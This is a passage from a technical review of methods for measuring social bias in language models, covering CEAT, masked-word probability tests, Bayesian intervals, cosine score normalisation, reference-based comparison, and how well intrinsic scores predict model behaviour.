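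CEAT's p-values are so low mainly because the standard error shrinks as the number of draws grows. If all the Vᵢ are equal and Q is at least N − 1, Vᵢ + σ²_between is exactly the observed variance of the effect sizes. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √N, with no term for the number of words. Suppose the CES is 0.02, which is negligible by any convention, and the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5:

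| Draws | Standard error | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00006 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | about 10⁻³⁶ |

Guo and Caliskan saw this in their own results. Five tests were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000, including the age test on BERT and the mathematics test on GPT-2, although no CES changed by as much as 0.1. They suggest adjusting the number of draws to the available computing power. This is reasonable for estimating the CES, but it makes the p-value depend on how much computing power the tester has.

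In Husse and Spitz's replication, every CEAT score was significant except the two for gender bias in BLOOM, a multilingual model, which both rounded to zero. Scores as small as 0.02 were significant in other models. Husse and Spitz describe CEAT as robust and say that their results differ only marginally from the originals, but GPT-2's career score fell from 0.34 to 0.03 and was significant both times. CEAT results are not always so uniform. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports only one CEAT test that detected bias in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with a CES of about 0.5.

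More draws add evidence about whether these particular words have an average effect of exactly zero in Reddit comments, but not about other men's and women's names. The average effect is almost never exactly zero, because any two short lists of names will differ slightly. If differences between names make up a tenth of the variance in the scores, the choice of eight names a side alone gives the CES a standard error of about √(2 × 0.1/8) = 0.16. That is about 30 times the standard error from 10,000 draws, and extra draws can't reduce it. By this rough standard, BERT's career scores of 0.92 and 0.41 are still convincing, but GPT's 0.19 and 0.11 are not.

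BERT's science score was −0.07 with one of the two sets of sentences and 0.17 with the other, and both had p-values below 10⁻³⁰. If the standard errors were right, two samples from the same comments would be very unlikely to produce scores with opposite signs and such small p-values. The published results don't show why the scores differ.

The formula for Vᵢ is also wrong. A meta-analysis needs the sampling variance of each effect size, which is about 2/8 = 0.25 for a test with eight words a side. Guo and Caliskan instead use the variance of the association scores, which was only 0.0025 in the six-name example. Correcting this would make some standard errors larger, but they would still shrink towards zero with more draws.

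A better test would keep CEAT's sentences, average each word's association scores over many contexts, and then shuffle the words between the target sets, as in the name-level test for SEAT.

### Filling in a blank

BERT's training gave it no reason to make cosines meaningful, but it did train the model to fill in missing words. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* uses this ability directly. Its log probability bias score compares how likely BERT is to put "he" or "she" in a sentence such as "___ is a programmer". The tester also blanks out the job, because BERT may prefer "he" whatever the sentence is about. With invented probabilities:

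| Sentence | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| ___ is a programmer | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| ___ is a ___ | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The score for "he" is ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.22 and the score for "she" is ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69. The difference, 0.92, is the bias score for "programmer". BERT's odds of "he" over "she" are 2 to 1 when the job is masked and 5 to 1 when it is shown, and 0.92 is the logarithm of that 2.5-fold increase.

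To test a stereotype, the tester calculates this score for every career word and every family word. The effect size is the difference between the mean scores of the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. The permutation test shuffles the career and family words, whereas SEAT shuffles the names. A significant result is therefore evidence about career words in general, but only about their association with the few gender terms in the templates.

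The paper compared this method with cosines for the uncased base version of BERT. A star means p < 0.01.

| Test | Cosines, GloVe | Cosines, BERT | Log probabilities, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| Race, pleasantness | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Gender, career / family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Gender, mathematics / arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
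| Gender, science / arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

The paper concludes that log probabilities are more sensitive than cosines, but the stars marking significance exaggerate the advantage. In the race test, the cosine effect is larger. It has no star because BERT's vocabulary contains only five of the African American names, and with five names a side an effect must reach roughly 1.5 for p < 0.01. The log probability test shuffles up to 25 words a side, so an effect of about 0.7 is enough.

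The significance stars for mathematics and science are also puzzling, because an effect of 0.85 with eight words per side would normally have a p-value of about 0.045. The test may have counted each template as a separate item, but this is a guess. The career result is the best evidence for the method, since its effect is more than twice as large as the one measured with cosines.

Subtracting the score for the blank job doesn't remove all of BERT's general preference for "he". The same paper found that 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative traits were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she". Since the two figures are almost equal, the most likely explanation is that replacing the second blank with any real word raises the score for "he" relative to "she". A single positive score should therefore be compared with the scores for neutral words. The effect size avoids this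 problem because a shift that raises the career and family scores equally cancels out.

The method's results also depend on the choice of words. The original flower test used a few simple terms such as "flower" and "insect" and gave 0.87. Husse and Spitz got 0.41 with similar simplified lists, 0.17 with every flower and insect in BERT's vocabulary, and 0.09 with the full lists. Rare words are especially difficult because their probabilities can be too small for the computer to store accurately. BERT also fills each blank with a single token, so it can't insert a name that it splits into several tokens.

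The test suits masked models because they can use the text on both sides of a blank. GPT-2 and most current chatbots process text from left to right, so in "___ is a programmer" they would have to predict "he" or "she" before processing the word "programmer". A tester can instead compare the probabilities of whole sentences, as StereoSet does, but this produces a different score.

### Intervals for each word

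A single effect size can hide that one or two words produce most of an association. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a Bayesian model that estimates each word's associations separately and gives an interval for each. The model uses the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of words instead of averaging first.

For the religion test, each of 15 words such as "rabbi" and "mosque" has four mean distances: one to stereotypes of its own religion, one to stereotypes of other religions, one to ordinary words about people, and one to unrelated words. The last two are control groups, which SEAT lacks. The model is hierarchical, meaning that it assumes the means for individual words come from a shared distribution. For the mean distance a_w of word w to its own stereotypes, it assumes

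$$a_w\sim \text{Normal}(\bar a,\sigma_a),\qquad \bar a\sim \text{Normal}(1,\,0.3),\qquad \sigma_a\sim \text{Exponential}(2)$$

The other three means have the same structure. The last two expressions are the priors, which describe plausible values before the model is fitted to any data.

The shared distribution pulls unreliable estimates towards the overall mean. Suppose the overall mean distance is 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between words. One word has a mean distance of 0.70 from four stereotypes, and its individual distances have a standard deviation of 0.10. The word's mean has a standard error of 0.10/√4 = 0.05, the same as the standard deviation between words, so the model weights the word's mean and the overall mean equally and estimates 0.80. With 16 stereotypes, the estimate would be 0.74 because the word's own data would get more weight.

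Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to static embeddings from Google News, GloVe and Reddit. The 89% intervals were wide, and for religion the words were not systematically closer to their own stereotypes than to stereotypes of other religions. For gender on Reddit, the distance from the gendered words was about 0.6 for both male and female stereotypes and about 0.9 for control words. Debiasing mostly moved both kinds of stereotype together. In the religion test, it left the pattern for "muslim" unchanged.

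These are useful details that d would not show, but their conclusion that there is usually no strong reason to claim systematic bias goes too far. They judged differences by whether two intervals overlapped, which they acknowledge is crude. Two 89% intervals of equal width can overlap even when the difference between the means is more than twice its standard error. The model can produce an interval for the difference itself, which would be a better test.

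The model also has no term for the stereotype words. The religion data contain 165 distances but only 11 such words, and an unusual word like "hairy" affects all 15 of its distances. Omitting this term probably makes the intervals too narrow, even though they look wide. A version for BERT would need terms for the target word, the attribute word and the sentence, and its estimates would still describe only one trained network.

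### Making cosine scores comparable

Reporting the raw gap in cosines can reveal a change that d hides, but a raw gap from one model isn't directly comparable with one from another. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* explains why with a short derivation. Scale every attribute vector to length 1, and let â and b̂ be the averages of the scaled vectors in A and B. The association score of a target w is then

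$$s(w,A,B)=\cos(w,\hat a-\hat b)\times\|\hat a-\hat b\|$$

The largest possible score is the length of â − b̂, which depends on the attribute words and the model but not on the target. For 25 pairs of gender words, this length was 0.568 in the uncased base version of BERT, 1.123 in the large version and 0.235 in RoBERTa. A score of 0.2 would be about 85% of the maximum in RoBERTa but about 18% in BERT-large.

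Dividing by the length solves this part of the problem. In the two-dimensional example with John and Amy, the length is 0.849, so John's score of 0.323 becomes 0.38 and Amy's −0.247 becomes −0.29, on a scale from −1 to 1. The division has no effect on d or p. It can hide successful debiasing, since a method that brings the career and family vectors closer together shrinks both the length and the scores, so a paper should report the length too.

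Equal limits don't make scores fully comparable either. In the earlier example of crowded vectors, a shared component made every association score a tenth as large. Dividing by the length would only bring the scores back to about a third of their original size, because the targets also contain the shared component. Subtracting the average vector first would remove the shared component.

The same paper's second requirement, which it calls trustworthiness, is that a score may indicate no bias only if every target is equally close to both attribute sets. The association score of one word meets this requirement, but d doesn't, since opposite associations can cancel. Real vectors always have at least tiny differences, so a score that meets the requirement will almost never reach zero, and the tester still needs to know what value chance would produce.

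Schröder and colleagues proposed a replacement score called SAME, which can measure two patterns separately. "Stereotype" means that groups of words lean in different directions, as when engineers are closer to male terms and nurses to female terms. "Skew" means that the whole set of words leans one way on average. SEAT's d measures only stereotype, so it would miss the bias in a model that associated every occupation with men equally. They tested the scores by retraining BERT on deliberately biased text. This is a better check than counting significant results, because the tester knows which bias should appear.

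Another cosine score, Direct Bias, measures how closely neutral words align with a gender direction estimated from pairs such as "man" and "woman". In BERT, two unusual pairs out of 25 largely determined that direction, so the score still depends on word choice even though it replaces the attribute sets with a single direction.

### Comparing a model with a reference

A company that fine-tunes a language model may care more about whether training made it worse than about its absolute score. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński et al., 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with a reference, usually the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can rearrange hidden states, the vectors inside a model, in ways that change cosines without changing what the model has learned.

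Their method describes each sentence by its cosine similarity to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. Both models process the same anchors, so the resulting lists of 1,000 numbers have the same meaning in each. The tester then measures the ordinary straight-line distance from sentences about a social group to positive and negative sentences. The bias B is the mean distance to the negative sentences minus the mean distance to the positive ones, and the final measure is the change:

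$$\Delta B=B_{\text{fine-tuned}}-B_{\text{reference}}$$

For example, suppose there are only two anchors, and the reference model gives a group sentence the coordinates (0.5, 0.4), a positive sentence (0.8, 0.4) and a negative sentence (0.5, 0.8). The group sentence is 0.3 from the positive sentence and 0.4 from the negative one, so B is 0.1. If fine-tuning changes these distances to 0.4 and 0.2, B becomes −0.2 and ΔB is −0.3, which means the group sentence has moved towards the negative one.

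Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, once on harmless data and once on harmful data. They then averaged the weights of the two versions in five proportions to create intermediate models without further training. ΔB was significantly correlated with changes in the models' measured output bias in 15 of 18 settings. On one benchmark, ΔB scored 0.96 at distinguishing the Llama versions whose bias had increased, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a baseline based on SEAT scored 0.78. Each comparison took about three minutes.

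That baseline lacks the full SEAT's second target group, effect size and permutation test. ΔB also lacks a second group, so if fine-tuning moved sentences about everyone towards negative sentences, ΔB would indicate more bias against every group. Subtracting the ΔB of a comparison group would separate a general change in tone from a change in how the model represents one group relative to another. Jeliński and colleagues also note that part of ΔB may reflect a change in how readily the model refuses requests.

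They handled repeated measurements better than most of the studies that use SEAT. Their main p-values treat several groups from one model as independent, but they also resampled whole models, and the correlation remained clearly negative in 14 of the 18 settings. They also trained 21 versions of Llama on mixtures with different amounts of harmful data, using several random seeds. ΔB changed abruptly between 0% and 10% harmful data instead of steadily. They therefore recommend ΔB for detecting whether harmful fine-tuning occurred, not for measuring how much harmful data a developer used or identifying the affected groups.

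The method needs the hidden states of both models, so outsiders cannot use it to test most commercial systems. A ΔB of zero means only that the fine-tuned model is about as biased as its reference. To decide whether a nonzero value is larger than chance would produce, a tester could fine-tune the reference several times on harmless text with different seeds and see how much ΔB varies.

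## Whether association scores predict what a model does

A SEAT score describes the vectors for sentences such as "This is Adam". A developer usually wants to know something else, such as whether a program that ranks job applicants will rank women lower. Researchers call a measure intrinsic if it uses only the model's internals, such as its vectors, and extrinsic if it uses the results of a task.

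The career test, SEAT-6, is intrinsic. A common extrinsic measure uses coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. The WinoBias benchmark has pairs of sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with a particular job, and the pronoun fits the stereotype of that job in only one sentence of each pair. If a program gets 80% of the stereotyped sentences right and 65% of the others, its bias score is the difference, 15 points.

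To see whether one measure predicts the other, researchers compute both for a set of models and calculate the correlation, r. If both scores are roughly normal, the model with the higher association score also has the larger task bias in this share of random pairs:

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

If association scores and biased behavior are jointly normal across models, a correlation of 0.2 between them means that the higher-scoring of two models also shows more bias in its behavior 56% of the time. This rises to 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 86% for 0.9, compared with 50% for guessing. The studies below correlate behavior with effect sizes rather than p-values. P-values add little to effect sizes when the same test is used for every model.

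### WEAT and static word vectors

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* is the best-known negative result, though it tested WEAT rather than SEAT. The researchers trained word2vec and fastText word vectors, then made versions with more or less bias. They did this either by removing up to 5% of the training text, for example sentences that fit a stereotype, or by moving chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. For each version, they computed WEAT and trained a program for coreference or hate speech detection on the vectors. They then measured the gap between groups in the program's precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

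Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship between association scores and model behavior held for every task and algorithm. In English coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive for precision and recall with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they removed text. In Spanish hate speech detection, there was no positive correlation overall.

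The study's title is a little too strong, because WEAT did track coreference bias in word2vec. The study also left out debiasing methods that subtract a gender direction, a family that includes Sent-Debias and INLP. The researchers expected these methods to lower WEAT scores without changing the task results, but they didn't test this. They also thought a more complex model was unlikely to restore the correlation. That is a reasonable guess about BERT, but the study didn't test it, and papers that cite the study against SEAT rely on it.

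Differences between the words in the WEAT lists and those in the task data explain part of the failure. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists taken from the task data. Correlations with WinoBias became moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection were still weak or absent. A hate speech detector's errors may depend more on its training examples than on stereotypes in the vectors. In the original study, hate speech against women was unusually easy for the Spanish detector to identify, perhaps because those tweets contained distinctive slurs.

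### CEAT and contextual models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested CEAT, the version of WEAT that uses natural sentences, on 19 models including BERT and GPT-2. They scored each social group separately and measured a model's bias as the variance between the groups' scores. Each pair of numbers below gives the correlation using CEAT's usual pleasant and unpleasant words, then the correlation using 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words instead.

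| Task measure | Models | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (Jigsaw) | 19 | −0.12 / 0.04 | −0.06 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.42 |
| Hate speech detection (HateXplain) | 19 | −0.12 / 0.17 | −0.05 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 12 | 0.21 / 0.91 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | 12 | −0.03 / −0.46 | 0.67 / −0.18 | −0.42 / 0.38 |

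With the toxic words, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity and hate speech rose and one stayed the same. For gender and race, the correlations with sentiment fell. We would expect this if an association test predicts only the kind of bias its words describe. But the correlations with the Jigsaw task were still close to zero for gender and race, even though the toxic words came from the Jigsaw data.

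These studies have the same small-sample problem as a short WEAT. A correlation needs to be above about 0.46 with 19 models, or 0.58 with 12, to be significant at 0.05. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.19 with 12 models runs from about −0.43 to 0.69, so a correlation that low isn't evidence that the two measures are unrelated. Intervals like this are still too narrow, because several of the models are different sizes of the same model. Using the variance also discards the direction of the bias, so a model that favours men would get the same score as one that favours women by the same amount.

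*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* compared versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned on ordinary and debiased training data, with ten random seeds for each. The fine-tuning task was either to resolve coreference or to predict people's occupations from their biographies. The paper also compared CEAT with a probe, a classifier that predicts gender from the model's vectors and scores higher when gender is easier to extract.

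CEAT explained at most 36% of the variance in any measure of coreference bias and 8% in any measure of occupation bias, while the probe explained up to 84% and 35%. CEAT's 36% corresponds to a correlation of 0.60, so it had some predictive value for coreference. However, the coreference models were trained on only four versions of the data, and most of the relationship probably reflects the difference between versions with and without swapped genders.

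The probe also had an advantage over CEAT because it used the same data as the task, while CEAT used unrelated sentences. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) ran the probe on a different dataset, the probe explained only 2.5% of the variance. The choice of text may therefore matter as much as the choice between a probe and an association test.

### Evidence on SEAT itself

There is less evidence on SEAT itself. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, first checked whether versions of the test agree. They drew 20 random sets of stereotyped occupations and scored each set with different templates. If the templates were interchangeable, their scores should have ranked the sets in the same order. With the [CLS] vector, the correlations between templates were often weak, and some were negative. Even the scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there"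 had a slightly negative correlation. Results were more consistent with the vector of the inserted word.

They also tested whether bleached templates are neutral by comparing the words a model predicts for the blank. Relative entropy measures how much two sets of predictions differ, and is zero if they are identical. Compared with "This is the ___", the other SEAT templates scored between 0.56 and 2.35, while "The ___ is an engineer" scored 4.70. The bleached templates carry less meaning than the engineer sentence, but they still carry some, as May and colleagues had suspected.

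Delobelle and colleagues then compared several intrinsic measures with gender gaps in occupation prediction, but in only five models, so a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant. Most of the correlations were negative. They say this is expected because a higher task score means more bias, but that makes sense only for intrinsic measures on which a higher score means less bias. SEAT's effect size normally rises with the stereotype, so unless they reversed its sign, a negative correlation would mean that SEAT tends to rank more biased models as less biased. They advise against measures based on embeddings, except Tan and Celis's word-level version of SEAT.

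Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, ran SEAT's six gender tests alongside CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. These are their results for BERT after fine-tuning on RtGender, a collection of online comments labelled by gender. The SEAT averages use absolute values.

| Debiasing before fine-tuning | Average SEAT effect | Significant SEAT tests (p < 0.01) | CrowS-Pairs |
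|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0 of 6 | 56.1 |
| CDA | 1.06 | 6 of 6 | 47.7 |
| Dropout | 0.64 | 4 of 6 | 42.0 |

CDA made the fine-tuned model far more biased as measured by SEAT, but closer to neutral as measured by CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs is based on word probabilities, so both measures are intrinsic and their disagreement doesn't show which one predicts behaviour. The CDA model's effect size of 1.963 on SEAT-6 is also suspicious because it is very close to the maximum of 1.99. Fine-tuning on comments labelled by gender may have pushed the vectors into two tight groups, which would give a very large effect size even if the gap in cosines were small.

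The best evidence in SEAT's favour comes from Jeliński and colleagues, who used a simplified version of SEAT as a baseline. It measured how fine-tuning changed the association of social groups with positive and negative sentences. In Llama, this change had a correlation of −0.45 with the change in biased output on each of two benchmarks. The correlation is negative because a lower score means a less positive association. With a correlation of this size, the change in association would correctly predict which of two random cases had the larger change in biased output about 65% of the time. Their own measure had correlations of −0.68 and −0.84, which correspond to 74% and 82%.

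### How much noise can explain

If either score is noisy, the observed correlation is weaker than the true one. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{SEAT}}\times R_{\text{task}}}$$

Each R is the reliability of a measure, the correlation between repeated measurements of the same models. Suppose the true correlation between SEAT scores and task scores is 0.8, but scores from different SEAT templates correlate at only 0.3 and repeated task scores at 0.6. The observed correlation would then be 0.34.

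Task scores can be noisy. When Cao and colleagues removed prompts about religion that were already emotionally loaded, the correlation between CEAT and the sentiment of generated text rose from −0.42 to 0.11. In a small check with GPT-2, changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, raised the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%.

This is good support for the idea that associations in vectors affect behaviour, but weaker support for SEAT as a practical test. A single SEAT score is noisy, so the relevant correlation for a developer who has only one is 0.34. Averaging over more names, templates and seeds would reduce the noise.

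Another defence of vector tests is that they can reveal what a model has learned before anyone chooses a task. In the RoBERTa experiments, balancing the training data by gender cut one measure of occupation bias from 0.76 to 0.32. The bias returned to 0.70 when the researchers kept the model's vectors and retrained only the final classifier on the original data, so the vectors still contained the information behind it. CEAT was 0.22 with and without balancing, which seems right given that the information remained. But CEAT was almost the same, at 0.23, after the researchers removed names and gendered words from the training data, a change that cut the probe's score by more than half.

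This defence is hard to combine with the one about mismatched words, because matching the word lists to a task improves prediction but requires knowing the task.

### Embedding models that rank people

The case for cosine tests is strongest for search and recommendation systems that rank items by the cosine similarity of their vectors, because the cosine directly determines the output.

*Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) applied SEAT, with its permutation test, to an embedding model for job-market tasks and to MPNet, the general model it was built from. Both models had significant gender associations at p < 0.01 on SEAT-6b and on a new test that compared engineering with the arts.

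An association found by SEAT is a good reason to test a model's rankings of job applicants, but it doesn't show that they are unfair. Suppose changing the name on a CV lowers its cosine similarity with a job advertisement from 0.812 to 0.807. The applicant drops ten places if ten others score between those values, and keeps the same place if none do. The effect size can't distinguish these cases because it depends on the spread of the SEAT scores, not on how close the applicants' scores are to one another. Swapping names in real CVs would directly test whether the rankings change.

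*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) rejected SEAT for an audit of six embedding models used in hiring because the test's sentences are short and artificial. The audit instead measured the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions. An early version treated every pair of biographies as independent, which is the same error as counting eight sentences about Adam as eight names. With up to 290 million pairs in one profession, it gave p ≈ 0 for a difference of only 0.0046.

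When professions were the unit of analysis, two models trained to imitate another model's output still had much lower cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies than the base model (0.599 and 0.585, against 0.776). But after Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the dominant directions, the difference from the base model was unstable and sometimes reversed. Using natural text and a sound significance test therefore doesn't solve the problem that cosine similarity depends on the overall shape of the vector space.

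### Chat models

SEAT can run on a chat model if the tester has access to its hidden states. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) did this with the final layer of large language models, using the raw gap between mean association scores instead of d. Few commercial models provide access to their hidden states, so most recent association tests use prompts.

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave chat models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each word. The score is the share of wedding words paired with Julia plus the share of office words paired with Ben, minus 1. If a model pairs Julia with three of seven wedding words and Ben with six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 ≈ 0.29.

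GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on standard benchmarks. On questions that didn't give enough information to choose between two people, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. Yet on the word task, the eight models tested showed bias on average for 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 also tended to suggest that Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings. The study later appeared as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025).

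Newer models show the same split. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias in seven chat models' answers to direct questions, but most of the models paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers reduces some of these biases. These prompted tests, none of which is SEAT, therefore measure behaviour under particular conditions rather than a fixed property of the model.

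Bai and colleagues included a SEAT-style comparison, computing association scores with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and using their prompts as the templates. These scores correlated with GPT-4's scores on the word task at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by category, as we would expect if single prompts are noisy. The word-task scores predicted GPT-4's decisions better than the embedding scores did. An increase from 0 to 1 in the word-task score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

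The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a shift towards prompted tests and cites this study as evidence that they predict behaviour better. However, the comparison was unfair to SEAT in two ways. The vectors came from a separate embedding model, so the study tested whether one model's associations predict another model's decisions. Also, GPT-4 did the word task and made the decision in the same prompt, so its first answer could have influenced the second. A fairer test would compute SEAT from an open model's own hidden states and run that model's word task and decisions in separate conversations.
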